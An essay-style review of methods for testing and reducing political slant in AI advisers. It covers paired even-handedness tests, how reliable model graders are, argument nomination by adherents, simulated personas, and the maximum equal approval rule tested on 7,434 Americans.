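One disputed answer was a detailed homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had requested. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, but Claude rejected it because deliberately omitting two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules, not carelessness. A grader of opposing cases would likewise have to decide whether an omission breaks the rules every time an adviser left out an argument.

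The scenarios in that study were difficult by design, since each forced a choice between two values. Anthropic's graders seem to do better, though the raw percentages overstate the difference. In a check on part of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But the six models in Anthropic's comparison averaged about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. On that assumption, 92% is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement, equivalent to a kappa of about 0.56, compared with 0.42.

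In an appendix, Anthropic reports that GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one side got the more persuasive answer, with deeper arguments and better evidence. Claude, grading from the same instructions, failed those pairs.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of Anthropic's procedure to 11 models in 16 languages. Three graders from different developers judged the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the grader. Five of the six models in Anthropic's ranking scored between 89% and 97%, so changing the grader could affect a score more than changing the model. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tried several commercial models as judges and also found that they did not agree reliably on subjective properties.

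Yet all three graders found the imbalance concentrated in the same topics and running in the same direction. Under the main grader, gender, immigration and climate change scored between 60% and 75%, while every other topic scored above 82%. When a pair was lopsided, the better answer was 11.5 times as likely to be the one in favour of the policy or cause. A grader that can't measure exactly how biased a model is may still reliably identify the topics on which it is most biased, and that is enough to limit what a biased adviser can do unnoticed.

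The defenders' best answer to the regress is that an imperfect opposing case still limits the adviser. Auditors also use judgment and can be wrong, but they make fraud harder. The grader has a narrower job than the adviser, because it compares two texts under published instructions instead of choosing privately among thousands of arguments. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can rerun the test with a grader they prefer.

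The weakness of this answer is that the graders are all language models trained on much the same text. If they share a blind spot, their grades will agree but contain the same errors, and Amayuelas and colleagues did not compare the even-handedness grades with human grades. The training method that Phan and colleagues used has a similar weakness. It rewards answers that fall midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the examples are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance.

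### False assurance

A check that people trust too much could do more harm than no check at all. The best-known evidence for this concerns a different remedy for biased advice, making advisers disclose their conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure with a jar of coins. Advisers estimated the value of the coins for other people, who then made their own guesses and, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), earned money for accuracy. An adviser with a conflict of interest earned more if the other person guessed too high.

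Disclosure made the advice more biased, and the people guessing didn't discount it enough to make up for this, so it failed to protect them. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers who had disclosed their interest felt morally licensed to exaggerate, and also had a strategic reason to do so, since they could expect the listener to mark their estimate down. The same researchers examined both mechanisms further in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

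Both mechanisms could plausibly operate under a steelman requirement. An adviser who has just given the other side a generous paragraph may feel entitled to push hard in the next one, or may overstate its own case to offset the opposing one. But after a disclosure, people know to discount the advice but not by how much, whereas they can assess an opposing argument for themselves. The experiment therefore seems a better guide to the effect of a company advertising a 98% score for even-handedness, from which users learn that someone has checked the model but nothing about the answer they are reading.

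Evidence on disclosure is also mixed. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that some laboratory experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They are sceptical of the favourable results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. It also cites research finding that a 2012 federal law barely changed the average payment from drug companies to doctors, but led to larger payments to fewer doctors.

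### Omissions that pass a paired test

Suppose a model writes one essay for higher taxes on the wealthy and one against. Both are polite and 500 words long, and each makes four arguments with decent evidence. As in OpenAI's example answer on this question, the essay against makes only economic arguments and leaves out people's right to keep what they have earned. A grader that compares the essays will find them equally deep and courteous, and will pass them.

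Stricter instructions help somewhat. Phan and colleagues gave their grader a list of 38 manipulation techniques, including cherry-picking and omitting context. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's even-handedness test but 38% on theirs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and 41%. A model can evidently do very well on one paired test while a stricter grader finds some slant in most of its pairs. The two tests use different scales, though, so the gap doesn't measure hidden bias.

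A model can also do well on a single score while giving poor answers. One that hedges everything looks balanced but helps nobody, and one that argues for whatever position the user names is equally helpful to everyone but always slanted. Phan and colleagues therefore measure helpfulness and framing separately. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness, framing improved and helpfulness fell by about as much.

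Paired tests are also harder to interpret when the evidence favours one side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that models that focus on accuracy can appear biased when the facts point in one direction. Amayuelas and colleagues found that climate change was among the three least even-handed topics. Some of the gap between the paired essays may come from bias, and some from better evidence for one side. A paired test can't separate the two, so a developer who trains a model to close the gap may be teaching it to make a weak case look strong.

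The companies' tests also cover only a small part of what advisers do. Anthropic's is mainly about American politics, and each test conversation has one question and one answer. Amayuelas and colleagues had models write a case for, a case against and a neutral passage on each topic, then measured where the neutral passage fell between the other two. The language of the prompt accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. An adviser that passes in English may lean noticeably in Thai, where fewer people check for bias.

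Testing more languages and longer conversations would fix some of this, but it wouldn't find the missing argument about taxes. To find it, a grader needs a list of the arguments each side would want to see, from a source other than the model under test. The people who hold each view are probably best placed to write that list.

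## Letting people who hold a view nominate its strongest arguments

The idea that a view's own supporters should supply the arguments for it goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a student must hear the other side's arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as hard as they can. He thought it wasn't enough for the student to hear those arguments from his own teachers, in the teachers' words and with the teachers' refutations attached.

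Mill thought that in morals, religion and politics, though not in mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, most of the case for any opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour a different one. Someone who has met only a weak version of the other side therefore doesn't know why their own opinion is true. This was Mill's concern, rather than courtesy to opponents. He criticised the Catholic Church for letting trusted clergy read heretical books to answer them, while ordinary believers needed special permission. Those believers depended on the clergy for the opposing case much as a reader now depends on an adviser.

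Mill also wanted each argument in its most plausible form, and he seems to have assumed that believers would provide it, but they may not. A council that asked the height limit's supporters for their best argument would hear about sunlight, even if the economist's argument about land prices is better.

### How nomination would work

In nomination, the people who hold a view, its adherents, choose or write the arguments for it. A full version has six steps, and the organiser, usually the adviser, still makes decisions at each one.

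| Step | What happens | What the organiser still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the views | The organiser lists the positions people take on the question | Which positions to include, and which to treat as one |
| Find adherents | The organiser recruits people who hold each view | Whether to ask experts, campaigners or ordinary supporters |
| Collect arguments | Adherents write down their reasons | How to word the request |
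| Rank them | Adherents vote on the arguments | Which submissions are duplicates, and how to count votes |
| Edit | The organiser shortens and corrects the winners | What to cut, and what counts as an error |
| Present | The reader sees the result | Order, length and labels |

Some of these decisions look clerical but affect which argument gets nominated. For example, an organiser sets the standard of strength by asking adherents which argument best supports their view, which one would persuade an opponent, or which one matters most to them. These are the same three standards that led to three different objections to the claim about future people.

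Even so, nomination has advantages over an adviser's private choice. Adherents know things about their view that outsiders tend to miss. Almost any libertarian, for instance, would have noticed that OpenAI's example answer on taxes left out people's right to keep what they earn.

Adherents also have a reason to nominate strong arguments. According to *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, a devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against a group's preferred option, gains little by arguing hard and often doesn't. An adviser writing the case against its own recommendation has even less to gain, since a strong case makes the recommendation look bad.

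Finally, adherents who nominate a feeble argument can't easily complain afterwards that the adviser attacked a straw man, though a hundred recruited adherents can't commit everyone who shares their view. Their choice is also better evidence for the reader than the adviser's. In the earlier example, a reader who expected the adviser to miss or hide half of all strong objections could raise their confidence only to 59% on seeing a feeble one. If adherents would miss a strong objection only one time in ten, the reader could go up to 72%.

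### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Mill thought an argument does more for the listener when it comes from someone who believes it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested a similar idea in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low sum. The messages each participant received from the others were scripted. In some groups, these included arguments for a high sum, presented as one member's sincere opinion. In other groups, that member sent the same arguments, but everyone knew the experimenter had asked for them. People who faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who faced the devil's advocate mainly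 thought of more reasons for the position they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when the group knows what she really believes. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and afterwards each participant listed as many solutions as possible. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. The devil's advocate had no significant effect, whether the group knew she disagreed with her assigned position, knew she agreed with it, or knew nothing about her opinion.

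Being asked to argue the position removed the benefit even when the dissenter believed it, everyone knew she did, and her words were identical to those of a dissenter who had not been asked. This is a problem for a steelman requirement, because a reader who knows about the rule knows that the adviser was asked.

The experiments' support for nomination is less clear. The arguments were scripted, so the experiments don't show that believers choose better ones. They do suggest that an organiser should name the people who nominated an argument, but Nemeth's participants thought they were dealing with a member of their own group over several rounds. Nemeth suspects that role-play fails partly because nobody can change the mind of someone who is playing a part, and a reader can't change the mind of an absent author either, even a sincere one.

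Real disagreement also did better than role-play in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members truly disagreed were less prone to look mainly for information that supported their favourite option, and appointing a devil's advocate helped less. But the two may work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate persisted less with a losing choice. An adviser who presses arguments supplied by adherents would roughly combine the two.

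*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a version of this in which an AI system presents a group's minority opinions as if they were its own. This protects the minority from pressure to conform. If Nemeth is right, it may also make their arguments less effective, because the group no longer hears them from anyone who believes them.

### When adherents disagree

People who share a conclusion often disagree about the best argument for it. In this invented example, 100 people who reject the claim about future people, or give it little weight, rank the four objections as follows.

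| Adherents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Duties to those near us | Tiny chances | Particular people | Ignorance |
| 35 | Ignorance | Tiny chances | Particular people | Duties to those near us |
| 25 | Particular people | Tiny chances | Ignorance | Duties to those near us |

If the objection ranked first by the most adherents wins, they have nominated the objection about duties. If the top two go to a runoff, the objection about ignorance beats the one about duties by 60 to 40. If the organiser compares the objections two at a time, the one about tiny chances beats each of the other three, although nobody ranked it first.

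How the organiser groups the submissions can affect the result as much as how the votes are counted. If the organiser lists duties to one's children and duties to one's neighbours as separate arguments, and the 40 people split evenly between them, the ignorance argument wins with 35 first-place votes. If the organiser had recruited only moral philosophers, the argument about duties to particular people might well have won.

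The relocation argument therefore applies to nomination too. But nomination makes the organiser's influence easier to limit, because the organiser can fix a voting rule before anyone knows which argument will win, then use the same rule for every view. An organiser who can predict the votes could still choose a rule that gives the result they want, but that takes more foresight than picking a favourite argument directly.

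The organiser can also publish the whole ranking. Readers learn more about the opposition from seeing that it split 40, 35 and 25 than from seeing only the winner. Here, the split may arise because the 35 who chose the ignorance argument accept that future people count fully and doubt only that anyone can help them. That is a different view and should probably have its own nomination.

### Sincere arguments and winning arguments

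People who hold a view usually advocate for it too, and may nominate whichever arguments they expect to win. Supporters of the height limit might leave out sunlight and nominate land prices, because they think councillors care about money. An organiser can make this harder by asking supporters which argument would make them doubt their view if it turned out to be wrong. They could still answer strategically, but only by misreporting their own reasons.

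Most people seem to be poor at this sort of strategy. Robb Willer, who studied it with Matthew Feinberg, told Stanford News (2015) that "moral reframing is not intuitive to people." They asked 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage to write a few sentences that would persuade conservatives, with a chance of a $50 bonus for those who succeeded. Of these liberals, 74% appealed to values that liberals hold more strongly, such as fairness. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly, such as loyalty, and 34% wrote something that contradicted conservative values. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, 70% appealed to conservative values and 8% to liberal ones.

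Adherents may misjudge what moves other people, which looks like a reason not to rely on them to choose the strongest arguments. In later experiments, Feinberg and Willer found that arguments built on the audience's values were more persuasive. Conservatives supported Obamacare about 0.4 points more on a five-point scale after reading that uninsured people spread disease and filth than after reading that health care is a right. Liberals supported military spending about half a point more after reading that the armed forces help disadvantaged people get ahead than after reading about national greatness.

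But few people support universal health care because they find the uninsured disgusting, and many supporters would be appalled to see that argument presented as theirs. The argument about rights is more useful to a reader who wants to know why people hold the view, even if it is less persuasive. When an argument rests on a value the reader may not share, the organiser can add a sentence explaining why supporters care about that value.

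The same results also weaken the worry about strategic nominations. If people mostly write from their own values even when they could win money by doing otherwise, their nominations will probably be fairly sincere. Feinberg and Willer couldn't tell whether participants failed to see what would appeal to the other side or disliked using arguments they didn't believe, but either would make sincere nominations more likely.

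The participants were amateurs, though. A campaign organisation with a polling budget would be much better at finding the winning argument, and so would the professionals who often write each side's case in ballot pamphlets. An organiser who wants sincerity should therefore recruit ordinary supporters, even though their writing will be less polished.

### Views with nobody to speak for them

Nobody can recruit a pig, a person who will be born in the year 3000, or supporters of a position no one has thought of yet.

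Many living people believe that future welfare counts fully, or that we should stop farming pigs, and they can nominate arguments for those views. But nobody can supply the testimony of the animals and future people who have the most at stake. Well-meaning representatives can misrepresent people even when those people can speak for themselves. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give the example of autism, where relatives and carers have often pressed for medical treatment while autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma.

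Mill wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, we must imagine them and give them the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". An adviser can do this alongside nomination for positions that have no supporters, as long as it labels the argument as its own invention, so that readers know no adherent has vouched for it. Something like this would be essential in a long reflection, which could easily miss the answer if people heard only views that already had followers.

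### Simulated adherents

AI models can imitate almost anyone, so it is tempting to use them when a view's adherents are missing. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this in an assembly of 19 students discussing how to make their campus more sustainable. At a previous assembly, students had struggled to play assigned characters convincingly. This time an AI tool listened to the discussion, picked three kinds of people who were missing from it, and wrote a biography and a set of objections for each.

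The students said the tool raised points they had overlooked. Several of the invented characters asked about the cost to small businesses, and those questions went on the list for an expert panel. Some of the generated questions were too general to be useful, and one student worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". That worry seems fair, because the invented characters often included the university's own maintenance staff, and the organiser could presumably have invited real ones. The tool also took over the organiser's most delicate job, deciding whose view was missing.

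A simulated adherent can usefully nominate arguments only if it chooses the ones real adherents would choose. Wang and colleagues compared answers from four AI models with answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. For several groups, the models' answers were more like those of outsiders imagining the group than those of its members. One model, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, began by saying that it might not be able to observe the border visually.

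Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which people who mention a group by name are often not members of it. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which obscures differences within a group. Giving the model a name typical of the group, instead of a label such as "Black man", reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked for their answers. Among real Americans, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. Among the simulated ones they explained 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. Larger models were no better. A simulated conservative would therefore tend to nominate the argument a stereotypical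 conservative would make, and real conservatives who reached the same view by another route would go unrepresented. (Chen and colleagues tested only characters built from demographic details, so richer descriptions might do better.)

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, did use richer descriptions, for 640 simulated Koreans. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices on a policy question 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. If all pairs of choices were equally common, those rates would correspond to about two different pairs among the simulated people and between 13 and 27 among real people. Recruiting another hundred simulated adherents would therefore add very little.

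Jang and colleagues also built 498 simulated people from the records of real respondents to a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors. Before any discussion, 57% of the real panelists who took a side wanted to finish them. Across six models, the simulated figure ranged from 29% to 89%. After three days of discussion, the real figure was 59%, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority against finishing the reactors.

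Groups of simulated people show the same narrowness. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) ran 1,980 simulated discussions of topics from real citizens' assemblies and found about a third of the diversity of opinion that human assemblies have. Assigning characters to the models didn't make them deliberate as people do. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) cites research in which giving simulated people more political background made them more extreme.

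The best reply is that the methods are improving. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) agrees that standard simulated people follow the party line, while most real people form opinions issue by issue. Its method reproduced the links between people's opinions better than six older kinds of simulation on all three surveys, without making the answers less stable. But even a perfect match on opinions wouldn't prove that the simulated people held them for the same reasons as real people.

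Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring up arguments for people to inspect. Their simulated debaters nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over three rounds. The researchers couldn't check whether real people have these reasons, because the surveys recorded only opinions. The risk that they don't is tolerable when the task is to suggest arguments, since a person can discard a bad suggestion. Simulations are less suited to ranking arguments, because a vote among adherents is supposed to show how opinion is distributed among them, which is what the simulations get most wrong.

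The models that Carro and colleagues tested were less persuasive when they argued against the position they had favoured, so a model simulating an adherent might be least persuasive when defending the views it favours least.

### Getting onto the list

Before anyone can nominate an argument, the organiser has to decide which views to include. Few people would give flat-Earth believers a slot in a geography lesson. But an organiser who can exclude a view can keep its arguments out without tampering with them.

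Nemeth recounts that the Catholic Church used an official devil's advocate against candidates for sainthood from 1587 until it abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. This was a form of nomination, and Hitchens believed what he argued, but the Church still chose which critic to hear and decided afterwards that his argument was irrelevant.

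Defenders of nomination can reply that exclusion is at least easy to notice, because the supporters of an excluded view know that nobody asked them and can complain. An adviser can pass over an argument without anyone noticing. Publishing a threshold would make the choice of views more predictable. The organiser could admit any view that 5% of adults hold, though in 1700 that rule would probably have excluded opposition to slavery in much of Europe. Admitting any view with 1,000 signatures would help small minorities, but a side could then split into five factions and claim five places. The organiser could prevent that by limiting each conclusion to one place, but would then have to decide which conclusions are the same.

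An AI organiser's own opinions could also plausibly affect how it lists views, merges duplicates or cuts a text to length. Pradhan and colleagues didn't test these tasks, but they found that how much a model's position influences its advice varies sharply between models. In two of the three open models whose internal activity they altered, pushing against the model's position reversed its advice. Adherents could catch a bad cut if the organiser showed them the edited text before readers saw it.

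## Letting people who hold a view judge the adviser's version of it

In an approval test, the adviser writes the case for a view, and people who hold the view judge whether it is fair. The council's adviser could write a paragraph in favour of the height limit, show it to a hundred supporters of the limit, and keep rewriting it until most of them accepted it. This is much less work than nomination, because nobody has to collect, merge and rank submissions.

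An approval test also gives the adviser more control than letting adherents nominate the argument they like best, because they can only reject the ones they dislike. Take the 100 people in the earlier example who ranked four objections to the claim about future people. If each accepted only their top two, everyone would accept the objection about tiny chances, and no other objection would get more than 40%. If each accepted their top three, everyone would accept the objections about tiny chances and particular people, and 60% would accept the one about ignorance. An adviser who needed a majority could then use any of those three, including whichever it found easiest to answer.

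An approval test is also easier to pass than the ideological Turing test, in which people who hold a view must believe that the writer shares it. Supporters of the height limit would probably guess that an economist wrote a paragraph about land prices, but they might still approve of it.

### Steelmanning or the ideological Turing test

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger argues that passing the ideological Turing test should replace steelmanning in most arguments. He cares whether people can correctly describe their opponents' beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can imitate their jargon. He writes that what somebody believes is "a particular factual question", and that a person who steelmans has stopped trying to answer it. Swapping a mistaken belief for a better one also makes the mistake harder to notice. Bensinger would keep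 steelmanning as a way to think up new ideas.

The 2024 reply to Bensinger reverses this because people usually want to learn about the world, not about each other's opinions of it. Its author couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for Islam or extrasensory perception and isn't much troubled by that. If critics had to pass the test before speaking, they would point out fewer errors. Programmers often accept a colleague's suggestion with improvements of their own, and nobody accuses them of misrepresenting the colleague. The reply recommends the test mainly for conversations that have already gone wrong, such as when one person keeps distorting what the other says.

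Both sides of this dispute are thinking of two people who can correct each other. They may also exaggerate how deliberate the choice is. One commenter on *in favor of steelmanning*, who has taught undergraduates to read charitably, can hardly remember ever consciously choosing between the two. But someone who writes a rule for advisers has to choose, and each standard has a drawback. Suppose most supporters of the height limit wrongly believed that tall buildings cause asthma. An adviser who had to pass the ideological Turing test would need to include the asthma claim. One who steelmanned could drop it, but could also drop sunlight, which is what the supporters really care about.

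An adviser could improve an argument and still apply the approval test, by letting the people who hold the view decide whether the improved version is still theirs. Bensinger quotes a similar suggestion from Eliezer Yudkowsky for people who disagree with someone's reason but accept the conclusion for a different one. They should say so, ask whether that is good enough to move on, and be ready to hear that the original reason matters.

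### Maximum equal approval

If each side judges only its own paragraph, the adviser can still write one paragraph well and the other just well enough. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, proposed that both sides should judge the whole answer. Under his rule of maximum equal approval, of the answers that both sides approve of equally, an AI should give the one they approve of most. He modelled the rule on Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which asks editors for a text that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as an accurate account of their views, even if they still disagree with each other.

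Stray rejects the more obvious definition of neutrality, that the AI never changes anyone's mind, because people sometimes should change their minds, and an AI trained to prevent this would have to hide good arguments or lie about them.

To apply his rule, an adviser needs an approval score from each side for every candidate answer *y*. Call the scores *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*). The adviser first discards any answer that another candidate beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P*, and can be called efficient. The rule then selects

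the *y* in *P* with the smallest |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|.

Here are four invented answers to the question of whether the council should adopt the height limit.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the case for the limit | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Both cases | 0.70 | 0.62 | **0.08** | Yes |
| "This is a complex issue" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | No |
| Only the case against | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.31 | Yes |

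The vague answer has no gap, but the rule discards it because both sides prefer the answer with both cases. That answer has the smallest gap of the remaining three, so the rule selects it.

A survey can find the best of the adviser's drafts, but someone still has to write a good one. If the adviser had never written the answer with both cases, the vague answer would have been efficient and would have won with a perfect balance.

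### A test with 7,434 Americans

Stray, David Zhai Yang, Steven Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a large scale in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion, deportation and taxes on the wealthy, and used a standard survey question to define two sides of each. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to furious. Five AI models answered all 200 questions in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each question, one for each side and one balanced, bringing the total to 1,600.

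Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about it. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which "strongly disagree" is 0, "agree" is 0.75 and "strongly agree" is 1. A score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating a little short of "agree", not the share of people who approved.

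| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was efficient | Issues on which it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
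| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |

The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and each side's approval of it was less than 10% below their approval of an answer taking their own side. Grok's results show why a small gap between the two sides' scores isn't enough. Its average scores from liberals and conservatives were almost equal, but its answer was efficient on only one issue. The averages were close partly because Grok did better with liberals on abortion and better with conservatives on deportation, and these differences offset each other.

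Balanced answers had a much harder time winning approval on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray, Yang and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant who opposed school vouchers complained that "there are not two sides of this coin".

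The study is good evidence that people who disagree can accept the same answer, but much weaker evidence about whether they would notice a badly chosen argument. GPT-5.4 picked the arguments for both sides, then cut them to fit into 150 words along with an introduction and a conclusion. Each question got only one balanced answer, so the researchers could not compare an answer that used a side's best argument with one that used its third best. The relocation argument is about that choice. A follow-up could test it fairly cheaply by keeping one side's paragraph fixed and varying the argument in the other.

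Participants read balanced answers roughly 3,700 times and gave very low ratings about 150 times. A model sorted the written comments behind those low ratings. One or two people (1%) complained about straw men or misrepresentation, and about ten (7%) objected that the answer treated a moral question as a matter of costs and benefits. Some readers therefore do notice this second fault, which also appears in OpenAI's example answer on taxes. The other 3,550 or so readings may have involved no such fault, or the readers may have missed it.

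### What "strongest" means when adherents are the judges

In an appendix, Stray, Yang and colleagues say they want the strongest arguments on each side, since deliberately giving weak ones would be unfair. But they write that "strongest" cannot mean "most persuasive", because deception and manipulation can be persuasive too. They also know of no standard of fair persuasion that is both widely accepted and usable on every question.

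Their solution is to have both sides judge the answer. Adherents should reject an answer that makes a weak or incomplete case for their view, and opponents should reject one that makes a misleading case for that view. An answer that both sides accept should be the strongest *fair* argument. The idea is attractive, and it means nobody has to define strength. But they acknowledge that it is a hope, and the experiment wasn't set up to test it.

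The same appendix gives one reason for doubt. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, a tendency called the hostile media effect. Stray, Yang and colleagues therefore expect that as the arguments for one side get stronger, the other side will find the answer less fair. Suppose a balanced answer with two mild arguments scores 0.68 with each side, and the adviser replaces both arguments with better ones. Each side's score rises by 0.03 because it likes its own new argument, but falls by 0.08 because it dislikes its opponents' new argument more. The stronger answer scores 0.63 with each side, so the rule keeps the mild one. Nobody has shown that readers react this way, but if they do, maximum equal approval would favor bland answers.

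Wording the question differently could help. Stray originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represents their view, given that it may also represent others. An opponent of abortion could say yes and still disapprove of the answer because it includes the case for legal abortion. The 2026 study asked participants whether the answer included their view, and the overall pattern was much the same as for approval.

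When asked directly about fairness, people on average rated an answer that argued only for their own side as at least as fair as the balanced one, though the difference was no more than 2%. Adherents asked on their own would therefore let an adviser leave out the opposing case, so the rule works only because the other side also votes.

### Who decides what the sides are

Stray, Yang and colleagues gave every issue two sides, which for gun control were stricter laws and broad gun rights. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, put the same question to a different group of Americans and found six distinct views. About 61% of people wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted both regulation and the right to own guns. The remaining third were split among the other four views.

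To find these views, the researchers asked 1,208 people to each answer three of 60 questions in their own words, then vote on at least ten statements by other participants. They grouped people who had voted alike. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight AI models represented their perspective. An answer covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of views an answer covers, averaged over all the questions. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers reasonable. An answer that covered only the two gun-control views described above would score 2 out of 6, or 0.33. If views were weighted by their number of supporters, the same answer would score about 0.66.

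The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models covered it would raise the score only to 0.69. So about three views in ten belonged to people who didn't feel well represented by any of the answers they read. An answer could do well with both sides in the study by Stray, Yang and colleagues and still leave out most of the views people hold.

The two measures also reward different things. As Stray, Yang and colleagues point out, adding another view can only raise an OvertonScore, even when the answer becomes too long to read. Under maximum equal approval, the extra view can lower approval. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that models with higher OvertonScores tended to look more politically slanted in an earlier study, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. They suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral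 because it omits minority views. This is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

Stray, Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the sides by formula in future. If an answer has room for *k* positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should get one. With two positions, a group would need half the population to be sure of a place. The people with the mixed view on guns would be sure of one only if the answer had room for 20. The adviser would no longer choose the sides, but someone would still have to pick *k* and decide how alike people must be to count as like-minded.

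It also counts people and ignores how good their ideas are, which Stray, Yang and colleagues consider a strength. They are probably right for a council or an electorate, but in a long reflection this approach would exclude a correct view until enough people held it.

### Rewarding the side that refuses to compromise

Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, warns that bad actors could game a measure of this kind. The invented scores for the height limit show how easily this could happen. Suppose the supporters agree to give zero to every answer except the one that makes only their case. The answer with both cases now scores 0 and 0.62. It is no longer efficient, because the case against the limit scores 0 and 0.76, which leaves only the two one-sided answers. The case for the limit has a gap of 0.38 and the case against has a gap of 0.76, so the rule selects the case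 for the limit, which is the answer the supporters wanted.

They wouldn't need to lie to get this reward, because a side whose members sincerely can't bear to hear the opposing case would give the same ratings. The opponents could retaliate by giving zero to everything except their own case, but then the rule would be choosing between two one-sided answers with gaps of 0.78 and 0.76, which makes the choice nearly arbitrary.

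This was a small risk in the 2026 study, because the participants were paid volunteers who each saw one answer per issue and had no reason to think their ratings would affect a product. It would be a larger risk if an AI company trained its models on such ratings and campaigners found out. The company could limit the damage by recruiting raters at random and hiding the competing drafts from them. It could also set a minimum score that an answer must reach with both sides, and report when no answer does.

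### Predicting approval for new questions

An AI adviser answers too many questions for anyone to survey people about each one. Stray proposes training a model to predict what each side would say. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested something similar by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the study's 15 most political questions, using what each person had written and how they had rated other answers. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the predicted and human rankings of the eight AI models.

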